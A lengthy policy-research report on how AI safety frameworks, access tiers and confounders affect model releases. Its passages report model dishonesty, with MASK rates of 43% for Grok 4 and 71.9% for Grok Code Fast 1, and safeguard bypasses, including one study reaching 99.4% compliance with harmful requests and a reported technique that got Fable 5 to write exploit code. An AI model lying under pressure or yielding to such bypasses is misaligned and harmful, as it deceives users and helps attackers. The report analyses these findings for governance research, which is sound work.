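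Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for harmful help. Once they bypassed its safeguards, it complied with up to 99.4%, in every threat domain they tested. A comparison based only on direct requests would therefore make K3.1 Pro look very safe. A bypass does not give the model abilities it never learned, so Moonshot's removal of hacking data may be a more durable safeguard than its trained refusals.

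CAISI tested the safeguards of US models as the public receives them, with filters switched on. It tested the Chinese models as they would run on a user's own computers, with no added filters. It did not test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run themselves, which might have given different results. The comparison is fair as a measure of what an attacker can obtain, but it does not separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of publishing the weights. CAISI left the open models' trained refusals in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models.

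An analyst should report both how an open-weight model responds as released and what it can do once someone has removed its refusals. For a closed model, the equivalent of the second measurement is how it performs against an attacker who still has to get past the filters.

Comparing open-weight models with each other removes much of this problem. CAISI's 2025 evaluation allows this comparison because it included OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1-0528, which are both open-weight. If gpt-oss falls within the 5% to 12% range for US models, filters on a hosted service cannot explain why it refused so much more often than R1-0528. But this comparison leaves out any model that a developer kept closed because of its test results, and keeping a model closed may be one of the main ways a framework changes a release.

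## Comparing who gets access

Developers can limit who uses a model by keeping its weights closed. They can also restrict it to their own staff, a few partners, or people whose identity they have checked. Launch announcements usually state who can use a model, so outsiders can compare access more easily than testing time. Outsiders have a harder time finding out why a developer restricted access, because companies also do so when they are short of computing capacity or want to charge more.

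### A scale of access

| Tier | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Internal | The developer's staff | Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 |
| 1. Selected partners | Organisations the developer chooses | Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| 2. Verified users | Anyone who applies and meets the developer's criteria | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| 3. General public | Anyone with an account | Grok 4.5 |
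| 4. Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Kimi K3 from 27 July 2026 |

A release can move up or down this scale, so an analyst should record the date of each move, the tiers before and after, and who caused it. A model can also be at two tiers at once. Anyone can use Anthropic's Fable 5 for ordinary programming, but only selected partners get its full hacking ability. The analyst should therefore code access to ordinary abilities and to each hazardous ability separately.

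The numbers only rank the tiers, so averaging them would be meaningless. The step from tier 3 to tier 4 also differs from the others because a developer can't reverse it.

### Anthropic's releases from February to July 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems, which it had never done before. In later tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

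On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so the move to tier 1 came before the announcement.

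Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its decision to restrict the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under that policy had found that catastrophic risks remained low. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that test results changed a release, but weak evidence that a written framework did. The framework may still have helped indirectly, for example by giving Anthropic a reason to build up its testing teams.

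On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if the missing quality was precision. Anthropic had said that safeguards were hard to make both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". So the wish to launch quickly seems to have shaped the safeguards, although test results determined what they had to cover.

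Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners, doesn't have this restriction on cybersecurity.

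The switch to the weaker model makes a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that in a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

Anthropic's framework did not clearly require the cyber restrictions. Its Frontier Compliance Framework has two levels of cyber risk, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower one. Anthropic said it added the safeguards because the model scored so highly. In biology, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people make known weapons, which explains the narrow filters it already used. The much broader biology filters on Fable 5 came from a concern about new weapons, although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for that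 risk.

On 12 June, a US export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company opposed withdrawing the model, so Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed available without the directive.

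| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners only | Anthropic's cyber tests |
| 2 June | About 150 more partners | Anthropic's decision, after working with the government and the security industry |
| 9 June | Public gets Fable 5, while partners get Mythos 5 | Anthropic's tests of the model and its safeguards |
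| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic can use either model | Government directive |
| 26 June | Some US organisations may use Mythos 5 again | Government approval |
| 1 July | Public gets Fable 5 again, with an added classifier | Government lifts the controls on 30 June |

In over 99% of cases, the new classifier blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic added this safeguard because of another company's test, and the government was involved in the response, so an analyst should not credit it to Anthropic's framework.

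The episode also affects how to code later releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases. The headline of Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* called the result a "fragile truce". After June 2026, a restriction that Anthropic or OpenAI announces as its own decision may partly reflect what officials expect, as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 did.

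### Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the model was available that day to programmers through SpaceXAI's service and to users on every plan of the coding tool Cursor. SpaceXAI dated its model card 14 July, six days after the launch.

SpaceXAI said in its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Grok 4.5 still has safeguards, including trained refusals and filters for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and SpaceXAI says the model refuses most clearly harmful cyber requests. But SpaceXAI does not reserve hazardous abilities for a separate group of users, so someone looking for flaws in software gets the same model as everyone else.

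SpaceXAI has a safety framework, so Grok 4.5 shows that a framework does not necessarily lead to separate access tiers. Grok 4.5 may also be less dangerous than Mythos 5. On the CyberGym hacking benchmark, SpaceXAI reports 80.4% for Grok 4.5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic reports 83.8% for Mythos 5, which it restricted, and 78.1% for Opus 4.8, which it released to the public.

CyberGym cannot show whether Grok 4.5 is closer to Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8, because those two models are less than six points apart on it, though they are almost 80 points apart on the Firefox test. If Grok 4.5 is closer to Opus 4.8, even Anthropic might have released it without a separate tier. SpaceXAI's table is misleading on this point because it gives Opus 4.8 0.0%, which reflects the model's refusals rather than its ability.

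Moonshot, which had no framework, released Kimi K3 in two stages. It offered the model through its own service from 16 July and announced in *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) that it would release the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot released the weights four days later as promised, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

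The test result evidently did not change the schedule. This is only weak evidence against gating, because Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models in cyber ability. A developer with a framework might also have released the weights after reading the same report.

Moonshot's next release provides a better test. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and, as Maier notes, promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. The planned gap between launch and weights was therefore 12 days, compared with 11 for Kimi K3, even though the new model was much better at exploiting software flaws. If Moonshot used the gap for safety testing, we would expect the more dangerous model to have a longer one. The similar lengths suggest a routine schedule, though two releases can't establish that. Moonshot is known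 to have responded to its tests by removing hacking data from training, but it did this before the first stage of release.

The table codes the releases by the tier in force 30 days after launch or announcement.

| Release | Ordinary programming | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1 | 1 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 4 |

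The second column counts dual-use work, such as testing one's own software, because all these developers prohibit or try to refuse openly criminal requests. Only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different codes in the two columns. Because the table records access on a single date, it does not show that the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. The model was back at tier 3 thirty days after its launch.

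### Compute, price and publicity

A developer can restrict access because it lacks computing capacity, even when it has no safety concern. Anthropic expected high demand for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge subscribers for each use until there was enough capacity. The same launch also had a limit due to hazard, so an analyst who recorded only that "Anthropic staged the release" would confuse the two kinds of limit.

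A shortage of computing capacity can also encourage a company to publish a model's weights. Moonshot's own service could not meet the demand for Kimi K3. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing weights lets a company benefit from computing capacity that others have paid for. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. Moonshot's decision to go to tier 4 may therefore have had little to do with its view of the risks.

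Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to AI models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if their total revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. This restriction depends on a customer's size and line of business, so it protects Moonshot's income but does nothing to stop a small criminal group from using it.

Price, rather than danger, could plausibly explain why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing partners instead of the public. After an initial $100 million in free credits, Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Two months later, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 for the same amounts. Mythos Preview might have been too expensive for most of the public in April, even if it had been harmless.

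Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Calling a model too dangerous for the public draws attention to its capabilities, and giving it to some of the world's largest technology companies may win valuable customers, so the free credits could be a marketing expense.

Closed weights are especially weak evidence of gating. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights. Alibaba had no published safety framework in July, and a company that keeps its weights can charge everyone who uses the model. A commercial motive is therefore the simplest explanation, unless Alibaba publishes test results that suggest another. Counting every closed model as a cautious release would credit Alibaba with caution when its motive may have been purely commercial.

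### Telling the explanations apart

If danger is the reason for a restriction, the terms should differ by hazard. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fit this prediction. They have the same weights and price, so the cost of running the model can't explain why only partners got its full hacking ability. Sending requests to Opus 4.8 might save some computing capacity, but not much if it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology filters but with the cyber filters still on, which would make little sense as a way to ration capacity.

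Some categories that developers restrict are not hazards of this kind. Fable 5 also switches to the weaker model when it detects attempts at distillation or work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers who may lack adequate safeguards, but the same filters also protect it from competitors. These filters should not count towards the effect of dangerous-capability tests unless a test result led to them.

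A restriction is more likely to depend on testing if it follows a bad result, or ends after the developer has fixed the problem, than if it has a fixed end date. Mythos Preview passes this timing check if we accept Anthropic's account of why it restricted the model, but Kimi K3's countdown does not. At launch, Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the European Union or in SpaceXAI's consumer apps, but SpaceXAI did not link its plan to add the apps later to any test.

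A restriction that persists after the commercial reasons for it weaken is even stronger evidence. Anthropic cut the price of its Mythos-class models by more than half in June but kept restricting their cyber abilities. The later Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. The expansion moved some restricted abilities from tier 1 to tier 2, but the general public still could not use them.

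The last check is whether the restriction reduces the developer's revenue. Publicity and pricing are poor explanations for a limit that drives away paying customers. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would frustrate users. It also acknowledged "real costs" from a new rule requiring it to keep business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, but it did not say how much money it lost. SpaceXAI's model card offers some indirect evidence that restrictions reduce revenue. It presents the lack of such restrictions as an advantage of Grok 4.5, which suggests that the company expected restrictions to put customers off.

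A loss of revenue would still not show that a framework caused the restriction. The government imposed the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, which probably cost Anthropic more than any of its own filters did over the same period.

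## Separating the framework from company size, market position and culture

A company is more likely to write a safety framework if its leaders worry about AI risks, or if it is rich and closely watched. Such a company might release its models carefully even without a framework. This problem, called selection, can produce a large difference between companies with and without frameworks even if the frameworks have no effect.

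Suppose there are eight developers, four cautious and four careless. The cautious developers' models refuse 80% of dangerous requests and the careless developers' models refuse 40%, whether or not the developer has a framework. Three of the cautious developers have a framework, but only one of the careless ones does. The average refusal rate is 70% with a framework and 50% without. This gap of 20 percentage points exists only because the cautious developers are more likely to have a framework. It would disappear if we compared cautious developers only with each other, but outsiders can't easily tell which developers are cautious.

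Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A company with a poor record may adopt a policy to reassure regulators and the public, which would make frameworks look less effective than they are.

### Five possible confounders

The table lists the main confounders other than the capability of the model. An upward bias makes frameworks look more effective than they are.

| Confounder | How it affects releases | Likely bias | Possible measure |
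|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Money pays for testers, filters and monitoring | Upward for safeguards, unclear for timing | Revenue, staff, training compute |
| Market position | Leaders have a reputation to protect, while challengers need attention | Mostly upward | Leaderboard rank on launch day, press coverage |
| Culture | Worried leaders hold back risky models anyway | Upward | Conduct before the framework existed |
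| Country | Laws and official requests delay or restrict launches | Either direction | Legal duties, days under government review |
| Open-weight strategy | Publishing weights rules out filters, account checks and recalls | Upward for safeguards and access | Share of flagship models with downloadable weights |

A large company would probably pay for some filters and abuse investigators even without a framework, so comparing it with a smaller company that has no framework would wrongly attribute those safeguards to the framework rather than to money. The effect of size on timing is less clear, because a large company can run many tests at once but may also need more departments to approve a launch. Size is easy to measure, but a conglomerate's total revenue is a poor indicator of how much it spends on AI safety.

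Market position affects how much a developer loses from a scandal. Journalists and regulators examine a leader's launches closely, while a challenger may have to release quickly or give its weights away to get noticed. But a leader that fears being overtaken may also cut corners. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. One usable measure of market position is a developer's rank on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, on launch day.

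Culture is the hardest of the five to measure. Public statements are unreliable evidence of it, since the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct. Written policies can be unreliable too. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

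Measures of culture should come from before the company adopted its framework, because a framework can change culture. Suppose a framework leads a company to set up a strong safety team, which then delays a dangerous launch. An analyst who compares only companies with equally strong safety teams would remove part of the framework's effect. Culture could matter even at companies with detailed policies, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without its policy requiring it to.

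A developer's country combines several causes that can shift the comparison in different directions. The US government's request delayed GPT-5.6, but China's filing process may delay releases in the comparison group. Strict law also doesn't guarantee a careful developer. Mistral is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but it came last in the institute's index. Recording each legal duty and government request separately is better than using nationality as a measure of them all.

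### Apertus 1.5, an open-weight model with a release decision

An open-weight developer's releases will look less protected whatever its policy, because filters and account checks don't apply to downloaded copies. The developer may also take longer to release a model, since it has more reason to test one it can't withdraw.

The Swiss project Apertus is one open-weight developer that tests its models before release. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models developed mainly by two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team tested each candidate by hand, and its safety lead recommended whether to release it. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release.

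The team assumed that users would remove the models' trained refusals, so it removed them itself and tested those versions too. It also gave outside organisations early access. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, tested whether the models could help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and Orange Cyberdefense tested their hacking ability. The altered models produced realistic-looking weapons recipes, but in the cases examined, none was complete enough to follow at home or went beyond what was already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models much less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models.

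A developer can therefore release open weights and still make the release depend on evaluations, at least as a procedure. It is less clear whether the procedure could have stopped Apertus 1.5. The team found no reason to block the release in any of the nine areas it tested by hand, and it kept its detailed criteria private because they could help attackers. Xu and colleagues say the models' main defence against misuse is their limited ability, so the models would probably have passed most gates. In some areas, the team also justified its decision by pointing out that other open-weight models were no better.

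Apertus is hard to classify. The project has published a charter for how its models should behave and a document on transparency and copyright, but neither is a safety framework. It would therefore count as "no policy", even though its team reports basing a release decision on tests. Apertus also has no shareholders to satisfy, so a commercial open-weight developer might find the same procedure harder to follow.

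### A worked example from the Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index gives each of nine developers an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, and the overall score is the average.

| With a framework | Score | Without a framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Z.ai | 0.88 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Alibaba | 0.87 |
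| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Mistral | 0.33 |
| xAI | 0.65 | | |
| Average | 1.78 | Average | 0.64 |

The gap is 1.15 points before rounding the averages. To find out how easily chance could produce it, we can use a permutation test. We keep the nine scores fixed, remove the labels, and consider every way of choosing four companies to be the group without a framework. There are 126 ways. In only three of them is the gap at least as large as the real one:

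p = 3/126 ≈ 0.024

This result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. If frameworks were unrelated to scores and every choice of four companies were equally likely, a gap this large would appear about once in 42 tries.

But the test only addresses luck. It assumes that any four companies were equally likely to lack a framework, and selection makes that doubtful. The sample isn't random either. The institute chose companies mainly by their position on Arena, but also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

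The scores also partly measure the thing we are trying to explain. One of the six domains grades safety frameworks, so a company without one loses points by definition. Another grades information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's survey. Four of the five companies with a framework answered it, compared with one of the four without. Converting the letter grades to points gives the gap in each domain:

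| Domain | Average with a framework | Average without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.42 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.46 |

The gap is smallest in current harms, the domain closest to how released models behave. It covers safety benchmarks, resistance to attacks, privacy, real incidents and military use. The gap would be at least as large in 31 of the 126 possible splits, or about a quarter, so chance could easily explain it. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F.

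This domain is also an imperfect measure of release safety. Companies with more users have more opportunities to cause harm and be sued, which may lower the scores of the large American developers. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that frameworks do nothing, but it suggests that much of the overall gap comes from paperwork and disclosure.

The result also depends heavily on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the gap falls from 1.15 to about 0.35. Three of the 15 ways to choose four companies from the remaining six give a gap at least this large, so p rises to 0.2. Removing the three highest scorers is bound to shrink the gap, so this doesn't prove that frameworks have little effect. But about 0.80 of the 1.15 points comes from whatever makes those three companies different, which may not be their frameworks.

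### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Economists have studied the same problem with far more data. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Member companies had to adopt more than 100 management practices. Like AI developers with a framework, they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

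*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The government required all facilities above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, so reporting did not depend on membership in the way that an AI company's safety disclosures depend on having a framework.

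King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. To control for scale and type of business, they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, then measured how far the real emissions were above or below the prediction. They measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join the programme, but so were companies that polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox had predicted this, partly because a company could point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it had taken care. An AI developer with a poor record might want a safety framework for the same reason, so we shouldn't assume that companies with frameworks were already cautious before they adopted them.

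Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The difference was about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement, and it was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, because only companies that joined or left during the period could then provide evidence. They concluded that the programme probably had not sped up improvement, but were cautious about saying it had slowed improvement.

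Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Similarly, AI companies with frameworks could look less safe if they disclose more of their failures.

Later studies dealt with selection more directly. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. One was whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9%.

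*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, reached a much more favourable result, estimating that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year. Matching members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics gave an estimate of only 0.66. Both methods suggest that the programme helped, but the first estimate is more than four times the second. Since the effect is this uncertain even with data from nearly 3,000 plants, an estimate from nine AI developers deserves little confidence.

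An instrument for AI frameworks would be hard to find. California's revenue threshold might serve as one, since companies just above and just below it would be similar in size, but the law would require a framework only of those above it. However, there are probably too few frontier developers near the threshold.

The chemical industry replied to its critics that the programme had changed. It had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* notes that independent certification became mandatory for all members in 2005. King later became more positive. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited research that found members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced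 toxic waste.

Outside enforcement may explain why some programmes work better than others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) contrasts Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which experts generally consider more successful. The nuclear body may have done better because a government regulator could monitor it and punish companies. Voluntary AI frameworks may therefore have different effects from those that California can enforce, so averaging the two could give an estimate that is wrong for both.

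### The White House commitments

The closest precedent in AI is a study of the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

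Companies that signed the commitments earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13.3%. This pattern alone doesn't show that the commitments improved behaviour or that companies with more time improved more.

However, every company in the study signed, so it has no comparison group. To estimate the effect of signing, we would need scores for similar companies that did not sign. Comparing early with late signatories does not measure that effect, and the two cohorts were different kinds of company. The first consisted almost entirely of leading AI developers, while the second included Adobe, Salesforce and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fitted the first cohort's business practices better, since both cohorts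 had had more than 15 months to act.

Inflection signed in July 2023 with the leaders but scored only 36.7%, below the average for the September cohort. The other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74.4%. Forum membership therefore predicts the scores better than the date of signing does. Inflection is a single case, but its score is what we would expect if the type of company mattered more than the date.

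The scores also share some of the safety index's weaknesses. A company that did something without publishing it got no credit. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but several of them did not make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report whether they had acted differently than they would have without the commitments. Such reports would address the counterfactual directly, but companies have an obvious interest in exaggerating the change.

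### Matching, stratifying and sensitivity analysis

With nine developers, matching means looking for pairs that differ mainly in whether they have a framework. Meta and Alibaba are one reasonable pair, since both are large internet companies that fund AI research from their other businesses. Meta scores 0.45 points higher than Alibaba overall in the index but one point lower on current harms, so the pair supports opposite conclusions depending on which score is compared. Anthropic and OpenAI have no good match, because none of the four developers without a framework has a similar market position.

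Stratifying means comparing companies only within groups that share a confounder, such as country. Stratifying by country fails completely here because no country has companies in both groups. In the permutation test, we could exchange labels only between companies from the same country, so the number of possible arrangements would fall from 126 to one.

Regression can't isolate the effect of frameworks. Among these nine companies, the ones with frameworks are exactly the American ones, so no calculation can separate the effect of having a framework from the effect of being American. Even without that overlap, a regression would have to estimate seven numbers from nine scores: a baseline, the effect of frameworks and the effects of five confounders.

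Adding developers to the comparison would help more than improving the methods. Cohere is a Canadian company with a framework, although its policy has no capability thresholds. DeepSeek will count as a Chinese developer with a framework once it releases models under its new policy. An American frontier developer without a framework would be the most useful addition, but California's law now makes that unlikely except among smaller companies.

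Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. Their membership therefore can't be a result of having one, and it is a rough sign that they were already interested in safety. Suppose this interest multiplied each founder's odds of having a framework by *k*. Of the 126 possible arrangements, 15 give a framework to all three founders, 60 to two of them, 45 to one and 6 to none. The three arrangements with a gap as large as the real one all give it to all three founders, so

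p = 3*k*³ / (15*k*³ + 60*k*² + 45*k* + 6)

If *k* is 1, this gives the original p of 0.024. If *k* is 2, p rises to 0.053 and the result is no longer significant. At 5 it is about 0.10, and it approaches 0.2 as *k* grows. A doubling of the odds is easy to believe, because the three companies had already founded a safety organisation together.

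## Following one developer before and after it adopts a framework

Another way to deal with confounders is to compare a developer's releases with its own earlier ones. This removes the effect of anything that stays the same, including things that are hard to measure well, such as how much a company's leaders worry about AI. For example, xAI was an American company led by Elon Musk and was trying to catch up with larger rivals both before and after it adopted a safety policy in August 2025, so none of these facts can explain a difference between its releases in July and November of that year.

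A before-and-after comparison does not remove the effect of other things that change over the same period. Suppose a developer's models refuse 60% of dangerous requests before it adopts a framework and 75% afterwards. If better training methods would have raised the figure to 70% regardless, the framework accounts for only 5 of the 15 points. In AI, the change that would have happened anyway can be very large. Within a year, a developer's models may become much more capable, its rivals may release new safeguards for it to copy, and a new law may take effect. The company may also change. According to Axios, Grok 4.5 was the first model from Musk's company since it went public and acquired Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

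The timing of adoption can also mislead. Companies often write a policy after an embarrassing failure, and a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually bad one. Economists know this problem from job training programmes, where people tend to enrol just after losing income and would have recovered some of it without the training. A developer that adopts a framework after a scandal might likewise have improved without it.

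### xAI before its policy

xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), short for "risk management framework", had a table of benchmarks, but xAI wrote "X%" where the thresholds should have been. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it suggested 15% as an example, although the best models already scored 35.4%. It intended to choose the real benchmarks and thresholds in a later version. xAI left the same placeholders in a version dated 20 February.

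As *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* recounts, the Midas Project pointed out that the draft covered only future models "not currently in development". That excluded xAI's next flagship, Grok 4, which the company later disclosed it had already begun training in about September 2024. xAI had planned to revise the draft within three months, but it took six.

Meanwhile, on 9 July, xAI released Grok 4. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no system card and did not answer questions about whether one existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and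 advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Marks and Barak both worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could confirm that xAI had published no report. Hendrycks was better placed to know what xAI had done privately, though as an adviser he was not neutral. His reply doesn't contradict their complaint, because a company can run tests without publishing the results.

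If Hendrycks was right, xAI was already testing for dangerous capabilities before it had a policy. Adopting a policy might then have changed what xAI published without changing what it tested or released. Grok 4 would therefore be a poor example of an untested release, even though xAI launched it without a published commitment.

Microsoft ran its own evaluations of Grok 4, which it offers to its cloud customers. Its *Grok 4* page describes the model as "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and offered through the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. If Microsoft ran the same tests on later Grok models and published the scores, the results would be a much better before-and-after measure than xAI's own reports.

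July 2025 was also an unusually bad month for xAI. Nolan reports that an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler the week before, and that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI apologised for the first problem and changed Grok 4's instructions to deal with the second. xAI would probably have tried to avoid similar embarrassments with its next models even if it had never written a policy.

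### The August 2025 policy and Grok Code Fast 1

xAI published its policy on 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date, which makes Grok 4's documentation lag 42 days. In the policy, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits that a model had to meet for deployment. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

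MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same thing neutrally. If the two answers contradict each other, the one given under pressure counts as a lie. Grok 4, then xAI's newest flagship, lied on 43% of the questions, so it was already within the limit when xAI published that limit.

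Six days later, xAI reported a model that did not. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released it anyway, arguing in the card that the result did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas.

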